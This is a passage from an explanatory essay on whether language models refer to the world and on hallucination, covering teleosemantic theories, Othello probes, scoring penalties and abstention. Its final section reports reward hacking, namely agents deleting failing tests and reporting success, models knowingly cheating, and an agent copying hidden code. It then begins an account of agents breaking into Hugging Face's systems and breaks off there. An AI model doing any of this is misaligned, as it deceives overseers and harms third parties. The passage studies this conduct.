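The diagram by Floridi and colleagues also has an arrow directly from people to the world, which stands for experience, such as seeing that snow is white. The model's path has no such arrow and runs from a prompt through the trained model to an output, which a human reader then interprets. The definition of soundness therefore compares the model with people's best sources. As they acknowledge, a false answer can meet this definition, just as it can have source support.

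They largely agree with Mandelkern and Linzen about the causal facts. People interact with the world and write about it, and developers then train models on the writing. The two sides disagree about whether a connection to the world that runs through other people can count as the model's own.

### Information and selection

Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that it can. In the account they published in February 2026, an internal state refers to something if it meets two conditions:

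1. It carries information about the thing because of some causal connection, which may be long and indirect.
2. A process of selection, such as evolution or learning, kept the state because it carried that information.

Carrying information isn't enough, because it is so common. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes smoke, but it can't be wrong about fire the way a thought can. The second condition is meant to explain how such error is possible.

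Certain nerve cells in the visual part of the brain respond to edges in front of the eyes. They also respond to some drawings in which people see the outline of a triangle that isn't there. Teleosemantic theories, named after the Greek word for purpose, count this second response as a mistake because the cells' function is to signal edges, just as the heart's function is to pump blood. Evolution preserved the cells because signals about real edges helped animals get around and find food. The brain also has to use the signals for these purposes, so a state that carried information without affecting anything else wouldn't count as a representation.

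Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models meet the first condition through text. The way people write reflects the things they have dealt with, so patterns of words carry information about those things. The connection is indirect, as is most people's connection to enriched uranium. They concede that a text-only model still differs substantially from a person, because it depends on other people's contact with the world for everything, while a person does so only for some things.

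The second condition is harder to meet, because pretraining rewards likely text whether or not it is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière therefore base their main argument on preference training. They describe a simplified case in which judges compare two answers and choose the one with more truths and fewer falsehoods, ignoring everything else.

Suppose one answer gives the daily limit for paracetamol as 4 grams and another gives it as 8. The judges choose the first, and training makes it more probable. Across thousands of such pairs, an internal state that carries information about real dose limits will help the model produce the preferred answer, so training tends to preserve and strengthen the state because of that information. If the model later outputs "8 grams", the state has failed at its function, just as the edge-detecting cells fail when they respond to the drawing. A model can therefore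 refer to the world even when its outputs are false, because reference depends on the state's function, not on how often the state performs it. How accurate real preference training makes models is a separate empirical question.

The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected in 2024 that preference training is a marginal procedure. Models are already impressive before it, and he found it odd that so small a step should be what makes their words about things. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive has little to do with being about something, since even quite simple animals have internal states about their surroundings.

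Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more cautiously that pretraining alone may sometimes be enough for a model to refer to the world. People can express the same fact in many different sentences. A model would need fewer parameters to represent the fact once and work out the wordings from it than to store each sentence separately, so training might favour states that track facts. They claim this only for limited domains, with board games as the clearest case. They also suggest that a prompt can temporarily set a standard of correctness that depends on the world. For example, if a prompt pairs some colour words with amounts of red, green and blue, whether the model gives the right amounts for "cyan" depends on the colour itself.

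### Cameras, bodies and an accidental twin

Coelho Mollo and Millière think a model can refer to things without a camera or a robot body, since text and the right training can meet both conditions. They also think neither a camera nor a body is enough. CLIP, a model that OpenAI released in 2021, was trained to match pictures with captions, and they see no clear pressure in that training for states that track the photographed objects beyond what matching required. Connecting an image system to an already trained language model only links one set of vectors to another. A robot body adds nothing either if the language model only turns "fetch the sponge" into commands and a separate program moves the robot.

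In their 2026 summary of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière single out newer robot models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics, as a more interesting case. Developers train these models on images, language, body positions and movements together. Training preserves some internal states because they help the robot bring about the intended result, so seeing and moving help determine which states persist.

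Because the account relies on history, it has the strange consequence that two models can behave identically even though only one of them refers to anything. Suppose that engineers set a new model's parameters at random and, by coincidence, every number matches the corresponding number in a fully trained model. The two models would give the same probabilities for every prompt. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that the untrained model nevertheless refers to nothing, because no learning process selected its states for anything, although brief training could soon change that.

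### Frogs, raters and Mars

Cojocariu accepts that training is a kind of selection but thinks it selects for suitable language rather than for representing the world correctly. Teleosemantic theories grew out of cases like a frog catching flies. A frog that strikes at shadows goes hungry, so the world it represents also determines whether it succeeds. On this view, a language model isn't tested against the world in that way. Even when a human rater prefers a true answer, training uses only the rater's judgement about a piece of text, so the model's contact with the world is indirect and depends on the rater's.

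Cojocariu adds that a language model has the wrong kind of causal connection to the world. A passing fly activates the frog's detector, and the activation stops when the fly goes away. Real fires are among the remote causes of a language model's parameters, but no present fire controls its internal state. Cojocariu calls the first relation coupling and the second mere ancestry. He imagines settlers taking a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of "outside" soon changes, because outside is now a deadly near-vacuum. The model still produces suggestions to step outside for fresh air until someone trains it on the settlers' writing.

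The point about ancestry seems to prove too much, because it would also imply that people today can't refer to Napoleon, since nobody alive is coupled to him. Cojocariu can answer that people first meet some things directly, as a child meets cats before learning the word "cat", and build the rest of their language on those encounters. This is much like Harnad's requirement that some words be grounded directly, and it is easier to defend than requiring coupling to everything one talks about.

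The Mars story is also weaker than it looks, because it shows only that a model's information can go out of date. A settler's grandmother on Earth might give the same bad advice in a letter, and she would be wrong about Mars but still refer to it. The story also assumes a model without tools. If the harness feeds in the current pressure outside the habitat, the model's internal states will vary with the reading and so with Mars. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the bearer of content in such an arrangement would be the underlying model, the temporary state of the whole system or one of its parts, but they leave the question open.

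The objection about raters is the most serious. The simplified training example assumes that judges choose whatever is true, but real judges choose what they believe. If most of them believe the myth that people use only 10 percent of their brains, training will favour internal states that carry information about the judges' opinions, which match the facts only where the judges are right. It is then unclear whether these states are about brains or about what people think of brains, since selection would have favoured them on either reading where the judges were right. Coelho Mollo and Millière regard traditional worries about indeterminate content as misguided in a scientific theory. But here the indeterminacy has consequences that users would notice, because a model that tracks opinion will repeat the myth and one that tracks brains won't.

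Automatic checks avoid part of this problem for code, because a program that crashes gets a low score whatever anyone thinks of it. No comparable check exists for most statements about medicine or history.

Rhee (2026), in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World*, criticises both sides for tending to treat reference as a link between one word and one thing, a view Rhee calls "referential atomism". Nobody can inspect such a link in another person. We decide that someone is talking about Paris because they can answer questions about it, tell Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and stay on the subject. Rhee calls this organised set of abilities and associations a referential profile. People build theirs partly from perception and memory, while a model may have a derivative version taken from language.

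A sceptic will say that the octopus could have a profile too, since it can stay on the subject of coconuts as well as anyone. So profiles may describe what good use of language involves without showing that the language refers to the world. Rhee's other, more useful complaint is that even if reference passes from people to models through text, somebody still has to explain which numbers inside the model are responsible and how, which requires experiments.

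### What researchers have found inside models

The classic experiment used the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares, and a move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues, in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), trained a small model called Othello-GPT on 20 million computer-generated games. The model saw each game only as a list of squares in the order of play, with no rules and no picture of a board. After training, only 0.01 percent of its top choices were illegal moves. To rule out memorisation, the team trained another copy without any games that began with one of the four possible opening moves. When tested on those games, it chose illegal moves only 0.02 percent of the time.

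They then trained probes to read the contents of each square from the model's internal state. The probes were wrong about 1.7 percent of squares, compared with 26.2 percent for an untrained model. The team also altered the internal state so that a disc appeared to have changed colour, and compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. This intervention reduced the average number of errors per case from 2.68 to 0.12, and it worked even for arrangements of discs that no real game could produce. In a 2023 follow-up, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a much simpler probe is enough if it distinguishes "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white, since the model predicts moves for both players.

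Coelho Mollo and Millière use these results as their main evidence that pretraining can select for states that track something beyond the text. They admit that Othello is a favourable case. It has exact rules and few pieces, while most writing is about things that have neither.

*The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models* (2026) examines how models learn to link a word to its setting during training. The researchers trained small models on conversations between adults and children, together with descriptions of what was happening. They gave each word two unrelated tokens, one for the description and one for speech, as if "book" in a stage direction were a different word from "book" in the dialogue. A model could learn that the two belonged together only by seeing them in the same situations. The models learned this link mainly in their middle layers, where attention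 heads, the components that bring in information from earlier in the text, used the description to predict the spoken word. The same pattern appeared in dialogue that included images and in a state-space model, a newer design, but not in a unidirectional LSTM, an older one. In the basic experiment the setting is itself text, so the models learned to link a word to a description.

A negative result shows how misleading good predictions can be. Vafa, Chang and colleagues, in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), trained a model on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems. Its predictions of where a planet would go next accounted for more than 99.99 percent of the variation in position. Newton's law of gravity generated all those paths. It makes the force between two bodies proportional to

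m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them, so doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The team gave the model a little further training on the task of predicting forces, and then had a program search for the formula that best fitted its answers. A model that had worked out the law should have needed only a few examples. Instead the search returned formulas that made no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The model seems to have relied on rules of thumb that were good enough for predicting paths.

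In the same paper, the team also trained Othello models further to reconstruct the board. Some reconstructions had discs in the wrong places but allowed exactly the same next moves as the true board. This suggests that training on moves favours the information needed to predict the next move, which can be less than the full position. We therefore can't assume that efficient prediction leads a model to the underlying facts, though it may in particular cases. The models were small and trained only on orbits or games, so the experiments don't show what a current general-purpose model, trained on physics textbooks among much else, would do with the same data.

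### Why a matching structure is not enough

The Othello probes show that some of the model's internal states are organised like the board. This match alone doesn't establish that the states are about the board, because they match other things too. Rotating an Othello board by 180 degrees turns every legal game into another legal game, since the starting position looks the same and the rules don't mention directions. The square C4 moves to where F5 was. An internal pattern that matches the original board matches the rotated one equally well, so the pattern alone can't determine whether one of its parts stands for C4 or F5.

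The mathematician Max Newman made a more general version of this point against Bertrand Russell in 1928. We can assign each of any 64 cups to a square of the board and call two cups "neighbours" if their squares touch, wherever the cups are. The cups then have the same structure as the board, as would any other 64 objects. If reference required only matching structure, the model's states would be about the cups as much as about the game.

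Something besides structure has to narrow down what a model's outputs refer to. A causal history could do it. When people record a real game, they write "C4" because someone put a disc on that square. Cojocariu gives the example of a photograph of a cat and an AI-generated picture with identical structure, where only the photograph came from the cat. But he thinks even the photograph only preserves a trace of the cat and doesn't refer to it. Coelho Mollo and Millière also think resemblance isn't enough, and would ask whether a system had been selected to carry and use that information.

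Probes can hide the difficulty of connecting a model's representations to the world, because the researchers supply that connection themselves. Gurnee and Tegmark fitted their probe to coordinates they already knew and supplied the labels "latitude" and "longitude".

### What can be tested without settling the dispute

Someone deciding whether to trust a model can leave much of this open. The accidental twin with the same parameters would produce the same outputs and react to every intervention in the same way, whether or not it refers to anything. Cojocariu, from the opposite side, holds that no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from one that had mastered language well enough. If either is right, we can't predict what a model will do next from whether it refers. A model that refers could also be unreliable, since a state can have the function of tracking something and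 still track it badly.

A safety researcher needs to know whether a particular internal state reliably tracks a particular thing. Suppose an agent deletes two failing tests and reports that all tests pass, and a monitoring program uses a probe meant to detect missing tests. The researcher can try the probe on new software projects, and also on cases where the likely text contradicts the facts, such as a project whose notes say "all tests present" when two are missing. If the probe's output follows the notes, it is not detecting whether tests are missing. The researcher can then change the internal state to see whether the agent's report depends on it.

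We can do all this without deciding whether the agent understands what a test is, but we need to be careful about how far a result extends. Gurnee and Tegmark's probe worked much less well within New York City than across the world, and the model that predicted orbits almost perfectly did not help identify the forces behind them.

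## Hallucination: why models state falsehoods and what reduces it

Many of a language model's statements are false, whatever its internal states are about. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open model, for Adam Tauman Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because his birthday is in the autumn.

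Researchers call a plausible, confident falsehood like this a hallucination. The model arrived at these dates by the same kind of calculation that gives "Canberra" for the capital of Australia, although the word suggests faulty perception. Many definitions also cover statements that have no support in a supplied document or in the training data. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) combines the competing definitions into one, which defines hallucination as inaccurate internal modelling of the world. This assumes that the model has some internal picture of the subject, which is plausible for Othello boards but doubtful for the forces between planets. The first definition doesn't need that assumption, because it can be applied by checking the statement against the facts.

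### Why text predictors produce falsehoods

Training documents contain falsehoods, and pretraining rewards a model for predicting them. But Kalai and colleagues prove that a good text predictor will produce certain kinds of falsehoods even if every training document is true.

This is surprising, because some programs never state anything false. One program could reply "I don't know" to everything, and another could repeat true documents word for word. But neither would match the general run of text, which is the goal of pretraining. The proof connects a model's success at that goal with a simpler task, telling valid statements from invalid ones:

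1. Take all the plausible statements of some kind and sort them into valid ones and errors.
2. Make a quiz. Half of it consists of valid statements, drawn as often as they occur in real text, and half consists of errors picked at random.
3. Use the language model to take the quiz. If it gives a statement a probability above 1 divided by the number of possible errors, count that as the verdict "valid". Otherwise count it as "error".
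4. Compare the model's mistakes on the quiz with the falsehoods it produces when it writes freely.

Kalai and colleagues prove that

rate of falsehoods ≥ 2 × rate of quiz mistakes − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ.

The reason is that both kinds of quiz mistake lead to falsehoods. If the model accepts a false statement, it gives that statement a fairly high probability and so will sometimes write it. If it rejects a true statement, it gives that statement very little probability, and most of the probability the statement should have had goes to false statements, because there are so many more of them.

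As an example with invented figures, suppose that real text mentions the birthdays of 1,000 people equally often and always in the same format. There are 365,000 possible statements, of which 1,000 are true and 364,000 are false, so the cut-off is 1/364,000. The training documents give the birthdays of 800 of these people, and a good predictor gives each of those 800 true statements a probability of 1/1,000. The documents don't favour any date for the other 200 people, so the predictor spreads the remaining 20 percent of its probability evenly over their 73,000 possible statements. Each of these gets a probability of 1/365,000, just under the cut-off.

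On the quiz, this model accepts the 800 birthdays from its training documents and rejects everything else. It correctly rejects all the false statements but also rejects the 200 true ones it never saw. Those make up a fifth of the valid half, so it makes mistakes on 10 percent of the quiz. The formula gives a minimum rate of falsehoods of 2 × 0.10 − 1/364, or 19.7 percent. The actual rate is slightly higher, at 19.9 percent, because the model writes about one of the 200 people 20 percent of the time and picks a wrong date in 364 cases out of 365.

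The last term, δ, which was zero in this example, is the difference between the total probability the model gives to statements above the cut-off and how often those statements actually occur. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its prediction error just by scaling those probabilities up or down. A model with a small δ is calibrated in a weak sense, like a weather forecaster whose average forecast matches the average amount of rain. A model can avoid the bound only if δ is large, for instance because it declines to answer much more often than people do in real documents.

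We can estimate how much a training set has missed by counting the facts that appear in it exactly once, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose the training data contain 10 million mentions of birthdays, and 2 million of them concern people whose birthday appears nowhere else. If we hide one mention at random, there is a 20 percent chance that the remaining data don't contain that birthday. The chance is nearly the same for the next mention from outside the training data. From this, Kalai and colleagues conclude that if 20 percent of birthday facts appear exactly once in the data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least about 20 percent of birthday facts. The exact theorem subtracts corrections that lower the minimum to 15 percent for 10 million mentions and 19 percent for a billion. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday or a country's capital wrong, because many documents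 repeat them.

Missing facts don't explain every hallucination. Book and article titles usually appear in many places, yet models have often invented references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", it answered "2" or "3" in each of ten separate trials, although the prompt contained the word. The model receives the word as the tokens D, EEP, SEE and K, which makes the letters hard to count. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that writes out its reasoning, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly counted one D. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) describes other cases, in which a model has the relevant information but produces a more common association instead.

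### Tests that reward guessing

The proof covers pretrained models, and post-training can make them decline more often. Kalai and colleagues observe that a program with a fixed list of questions and answers, a calculator, and "I don't know" for everything else would never hallucinate. They also argue that finished assistants still hallucinate because of how language models are tested. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any answer that might be right has a higher expected score than no answer. Developers use these scores to choose between models and training methods, so they tend to end up with models that guess.

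Kalai and colleagues examined ten influential tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, in which a language model grades answers to real users' requests on a scale of 10. Under its grading instructions, "I don't know" could still score lower (3 or 4) than a fair answer with factual errors (5 or 6).

A model can give far fewer wrong answers by declining to answer some questions. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026, the version published in *Nature*) compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, answered more questions correctly, at 20.6 percent compared with 16.0 percent for GPT-5-mini. But o4-mini gave wrong answers to 76.8 percent of the questions and GPT-5-mini to only 20.8 percent, because GPT-5-mini declined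 to answer 63.2 percent.

Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should take off points for wrong answers and state the penalty in the question. The test sets a confidence threshold t between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). If an answer has probability p of being right, its expected score is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t),

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.9 a wrong answer costs 9 points, so answering pays only above 90 percent confidence:

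| Chance that the answer is right | Expected score at t = 0 (no penalty) | At t = 0.5 (penalty 1) | At t = 0.9 (penalty 9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.30 | −0.40 | −6.00 |
| 80% | 0.80 | 0.60 | −1.00 |
| 95% | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

Penalties for wrong answers are familiar from school examinations and from earlier research on hallucination. The main new ideas are to tell the model the penalty along with the question and to apply penalties in the well-known tests. Special tests for hallucination already exist, but developers give them less attention.

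To try this out, the team used a simple way of reducing hallucinations. A model answers each question twice, and the same model then judges whether the two answers agree. If they don't, it declines to answer. On ordinary SimpleQA this reduced the accuracy of all four models in the experiment, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the questions stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty. (With no penalty, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.)

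The experiment shows that different scoring would make a useful method look good, but it didn't test whether companies would then release more reliable assistants. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary for general readers, also acknowledges that evaluations don't directly cause hallucinations. Users rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a question, so a model that adjusts well to stated penalties may still guess in ordinary use.

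### How often current models hallucinate

The same experiment, run in February 2026, gives separate figures for wrong answers and abstentions. The percentages below are calculated from the scores Kalai and colleagues published. The last two columns are for the method that compares two answers.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct, with comparison | Wrong, with comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
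| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 71% | 28% | 1% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 49% | 44% | 7% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 49% | 47% | 4% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | 37% | 30% | 33% | 34% | 20% |

SimpleQA's questions cover obscure facts, such as the years when a particular Mexican politician was vice president, so these rates are far higher than users would see with everyday questions. The team used default settings and warns against treating the figures as a controlled comparison of the models.

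Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 gave wrong answers about equally often, but for different reasons. Gemini could answer more of the questions correctly but almost never declined, while Claude could answer fewer but declined a third of the time. Neither declined often enough for high stakes. When the question stated a penalty of 3 or 9 points for a wrong answer, all four models scored below zero without the comparison method, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

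Some published "hallucination rates" leave out the questions a model got right. Of the questions that GPT-5 didn't answer correctly, it gave a wrong answer to 86 percent and declined the rest. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figure was 48 percent. The testing company Artificial Analysis reports this kind of rate for its knowledge test, AA-Omniscience. According to Live in the Future, GPT-5.5, which came out in April 2026, answered 57 percent of that test correctly, a record at the time, and had a hallucination rate of nearly nine in ten. Since that rate covers only the 43 percent of questions it didn't get right, the model gave wrong answers to a little under 40 percent of all the questions.

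### Does the fault lie in the architecture?

In *Incentives or Ontology?* (2025), Ackermann and Emanuilov reject the incentive explanation and attribute hallucination to the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. Like the sceptics about reference, they hold that a transformer learns only how tokens go together. Its output is often true where the training text is dense, but it must always produce a next token, so where the text is sparse it fills the gap with tokens that fit the patterns it has learned. A low probability indicates only that a phrase has little precedent in the data, not that the model recognises its own ignorance. They therefore argue that rewarding abstention would teach the model when people typically write "I don't know" without teaching it to recognise what it doesn't know. Their earlier paper, *How Large Language Models are Designed to Hallucinate*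 (2025), calls hallucination a limit that additions to the model can mask but never remove.

Their evidence comes from tests of a program they call a Licensing Oracle, which checks each claim from a language model against a structured database and blocks any claim the database doesn't confirm. No false answers got through on either of two sets of questions, one about rivers in the United States and one about philosophers. Without the program, the model still gave false answers, even when prompting or further training had given it the option to abstain.

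The result shows that an outside check works well where a complete and correct database exists. It provides little evidence about why the model makes errors, because such a check would block false claims whatever their cause. The failure of some abstention training also doesn't establish that all such training must fail.

GPT-5-mini's results also count against the strongest form of the claim. When instructed always to answer, it got 21.8 percent of SimpleQA right and 76.7 percent wrong. When allowed to decline, it got 16.0 percent right and 20.8 percent wrong. Declining removed about 56 wrong answers per 100 questions and only about 6 correct ones. A model that declined at random would have lost many more correct answers, so something in GPT-5-mini roughly distinguishes questions it can answer from those it can't. Ackermann and Emanuilov could still call this a learned pattern, but the pattern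 tracks the model's own errors, and they hold that incentives can't produce such a pattern.

They are right that no reward can supply a fact that is missing from both the training data and the prompt. Kalai and colleagues agree, since the unseen birthdays are such facts. Their proof would apply to any system that fits its probabilities to text, whether or not it is a transformer. According to Live in the Future, their work shows that hallucination is structurally inevitable, but Kalai and colleagues claim this only for calibrated pretrained models. The remaining dispute is over how well a finished model can identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

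### What abstention costs

Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, think that models are only moderately good at telling their right answers from their wrong ones and may never do it perfectly. They distinguish calibration from discrimination, which is the ability to give right answers higher confidence than wrong ones. If a model gives every answer a confidence of 60 percent, and 60 percent of its answers are right, its confidence is perfectly calibrated but useless for deciding which answers to withhold. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect. Yona and colleagues found values between 0.70 and 0.85 for most methods in the research literature.

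They then simulated a well-calibrated model that answers 25 percent of its questions wrongly and has a discrimination score of 0.71. To cut its errors to 5 percent by abstaining, the model has to withhold 52 percent of its correct answers, which is 390 out of 750 if it is asked 1,000 questions. The loss is still about 28 percent at a score of 0.85, and it falls below 5 percent only when the score reaches 0.95.

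The figures come from a simulation with realistic inputs and a strict target. Partial reductions in error can sacrifice fewer correct answers. In Kalai and colleagues' experiment, comparing two answers reduced Gemini 3 Pro's wrong answers from 28 to 9 percent of the questions, but also lost about one in seven correct answers. The simulation supports the claim that, with present confidence signals, a model that abstains enough to remove nearly all errors also withholds many correct answers. It doesn't establish that better signals are impossible, which Yona and colleagues call a conjecture. They also discuss the rival view that models hold more information about truth than current probes can extract.

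Yona and colleagues propose that a model should express its uncertainty instead of either answering without qualification or declining to answer. If an assistant is 60 percent confident about a drug's dose, it could give a nurse the figure and add that it isn't sure, so that she has the information and knows to check it. The hedge has to vary with the model's internal confidence in each answer, because if the assistant hedged everything, she couldn't tell which answers were less certain. Yona and colleagues reserve "hallucination" for errors stated with confidence.

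Under this definition a hedged falsehood is not a hallucination, but it is still false. Hedging makes the model more honest without improving its factual grounding. A model can also be confident and wrong. Yona and colleagues call such cases "honest mistakes" and think only more knowledge can remove them. They argue that newer models do better on factual questions mostly because they hold more facts, and much less because they are better at recognising the limits of their knowledge.

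### Documents, programs, doubt and cameras

Retrieval, one of several other ways to reduce false statements, ties a model's output to documents that the harness finds by search. In *Hallucination-Free?* (2025), Magesh and colleagues at Stanford tested commercial tools that use retrieval to answer legal questions. The tools hallucinated less than GPT-4 did without retrieval, but they still hallucinated on 17 to 33 percent of the queries. Consiliences' *Verifiable, Not Eliminated* cites the study against vendors who claim to have eliminated hallucination, and argues that they should instead promise answers a reader can check.

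Retrieval can fail because a document is wrong, as with the misprinted drug protocol, or because the model cites a real document that doesn't support its claim. When the search finds nothing useful, the model can still score better by guessing on a test that gives no credit for "I don't know". Retrieval also does little to help a model count the Ds in "DEEPSEEK", because the error doesn't come from a missing document.

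When a model writes and runs a short program, its answer depends on an actual calculation. Gao and colleagues measured the benefit early on in *PAL* (2022), using school arithmetic problems in which they had replaced the numbers with very large ones. OpenAI's Codex model solved a little over 20 percent of these when it wrote out its reasoning in words, and about 60 percent when it wrote a program instead. Current agents run code routinely. The program calculates exactly, but its answer will still be wrong if the model misreads the problem, for example by taking "three fewer than Anna" to mean "three more than Anna".

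Yona and colleagues point out that a model with tools still needs to recognise its own uncertainty. A model with a search engine no longer has to store every fact, but it still has to determine when to search and what to do if a web page contradicts what it learned in training. Searching for everything wastes time and may lead it to accept a bad page over its own correct answer, while searching too little leaves it hallucinating as before. A test that counts only correct final answers can't distinguish a model that searched because it was uncertain from one that always searches.

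Training a model to abstain or to state its uncertainty ties its output to its confidence. The drop in wrong answers from o4-mini to GPT-5-mini suggests what this can achieve, although the two models also differ in other ways. Yona and colleagues describe a difficulty with the training data. If an example pairs a question about an obscure river's length with "I don't know", but the model can already answer correctly, the example trains it to express uncertainty even when its confidence is high. The right label depends on which questions the model can answer, and this changes during training while the examples stay the same. A model may also learn a shortcut, such as hedging whenever a name is rare, that can be mistaken for self-knowledge. Other parts of post-training can also weaken the pretrained model's confidence signal.

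A model that is given an image can still describe things that aren't in it. *Visual Large Language Models in Radiology* reports 2,520 assessments of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans by several image-reading models. The models misidentified the type of scan or the part of the body in only 4.6 percent of assessments, but they invented findings in 74.4 percent. Even the best of them, Google's Gemini 2.0, which newer models have since replaced, hallucinated in 51.7 percent. When the models also received the patient's clinical details, the rate of invented findings fell from 81.4 to 67.4 percent. The models may have used the image better, or they may have made better guesses from the text. Researchers could test this by pairing a scan with another patient's details and checking which of the two the answer follows.

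Physical interaction ties a model's output to the results of a machine's actions. In *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (2022), Ahn and colleagues had a language model choose among a robot's skills, such as finding a sponge or picking it up. For each skill, the system multiplied the language model's estimate of the probability that the skill would help with the request by a second estimate, learned from robot experience, of the probability that the skill would succeed in the current situation. In a mock kitchen, the robot's plans were correct for 84 percent of the requests, compared with 67 percent without the second estimate. The robot completed 74 percent of the requests in the mock kitchen and 60 percent in a real one. This kind of experience can correct errors about whether a sponge is within reach, but not errors about biographical facts such as Adam Kalai's birthday.

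None of these remedies specifies what the system should aim at. The hospital's assistant could have all of them and still leave out the warning about liver disease because it aims to close queries quickly.

Even the scoring rule depends on a judgement about aims, because someone has to choose the confidence threshold t. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym usually does less harm than inventing the safe load of a lift. OpenAI's published guidelines rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but don't specify by how much. A threshold of 0.5 might suit a pub quiz but be reckless on a hospital ward. The hospital can use facts about paracetamol to estimate how much damage an overdose does, but it still has to weigh that damage against the harm of leaving a nurse without an answer.

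## Accurate models with wrong aims and what is done about them

Reward hacking doesn't always require a false belief. For example, an agent might delete two failing tests and then truthfully report that all the tests pass. It has to know which tests are failing to delete the right ones, but it uses that knowledge to get a clean test report, when the programmer wanted a working program. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, searched for examples of reward hacking in the reasoning that models wrote during its evaluations. It concluded that the models were aware that users didn't want them to cheat and cheated anyway.

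### Badly chosen and wrongly learned objectives

Developers can end up with an accurate model that has the wrong aims because they chose a score that rewards something other than what they want. Even with a good score, the model can learn to pursue something else.

A technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026 describes a badly chosen objective. During training, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing its code. It could send inputs to a hidden copy of the library and compare the outputs with those of its own program. The agent got into the environment where the hidden copy was running and submitted the original code as its own work. The score did not distinguish copied code from rebuilt code, so the agent earned a reward, and the learning process, working as designed, made similar behaviour more likely.

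The standard example of a wrongly learned objective comes from a small game-playing network. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained the network on CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the network for getting the coin, which was exactly what they wanted, but in every training level the coin lay at the far right-hand end. When they put the coin somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end of the level, still jumping skilfully over the obstacles. Getting the coin and getting to the end had earned the same rewards in training, so the rewards did not favour the intended aim.

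The two faults need different repairs. The library task needs a score that detects copying, or a hidden copy that the agent can't reach. CoinRun needs training levels with the coin in different places, and no change to the score would help.

### Measuring an agent's picture apart from its goal

A character that runs past a coin might have learned the wrong aim or failed to detect the coin, and its movements alone don't show which. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish the two possibilities by reading a model's representation of its surroundings from its internal state.

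They used GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on square grids between 7 and 15 squares wide. They gave the model the whole grid as text and told it to reach a goal square one move at a time. They then trained a probe to predict what each square contained from the model's internal state just before it began to reason. The probe correctly identified the contents of roughly 70 percent of squares. It tended to be imprecise about the positions of the agent and the goal, but even on the largest grids its best guesses were less than two steps off on average.

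The team then worked out the best moves on this decoded map and compared them with the agent's moves. On average, 82.5 percent of the agent's moves were right on the decoded map. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9 percent were right on the decoded map. In those cases the agent seems to have been heading for the goal with a faulty map, like the hospital assistant that had the right aim but a misprinted protocol.

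Chance could account for part of the 57.9 percent. In an open grid, two of the four directions often lead closer to the goal, so some wrong moves would look right even on a badly wrong map. The share was much lower, at 37.4 percent, in the most maze-like grids, where fewer moves are right. When the team altered the model's internal state, its choice of moves changed only if they altered every layer at once and at particular points in the text. The probe therefore detects information in the model but does not show that the model uses it to choose moves.

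Arghal and colleagues also took the goal from the prompt and didn't look for a rival one. In one variation, which hints at how a rival goal might appear, they put a key on the grid but no door, so the key was useless. The model still picked it up in 17 percent of runs, and 75 percent of its mistaken moves were towards it. They conjecture, but didn't test, that the model had learned from games that keys bring progress, and that this association sometimes competed with the instruction.

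### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". The most detailed evidence about their reasons comes from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). METR and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI and examined about 1,300 transcripts, which included the agents' written reasoning. Words such as "believed" and "wanted" below summarise that reasoning.

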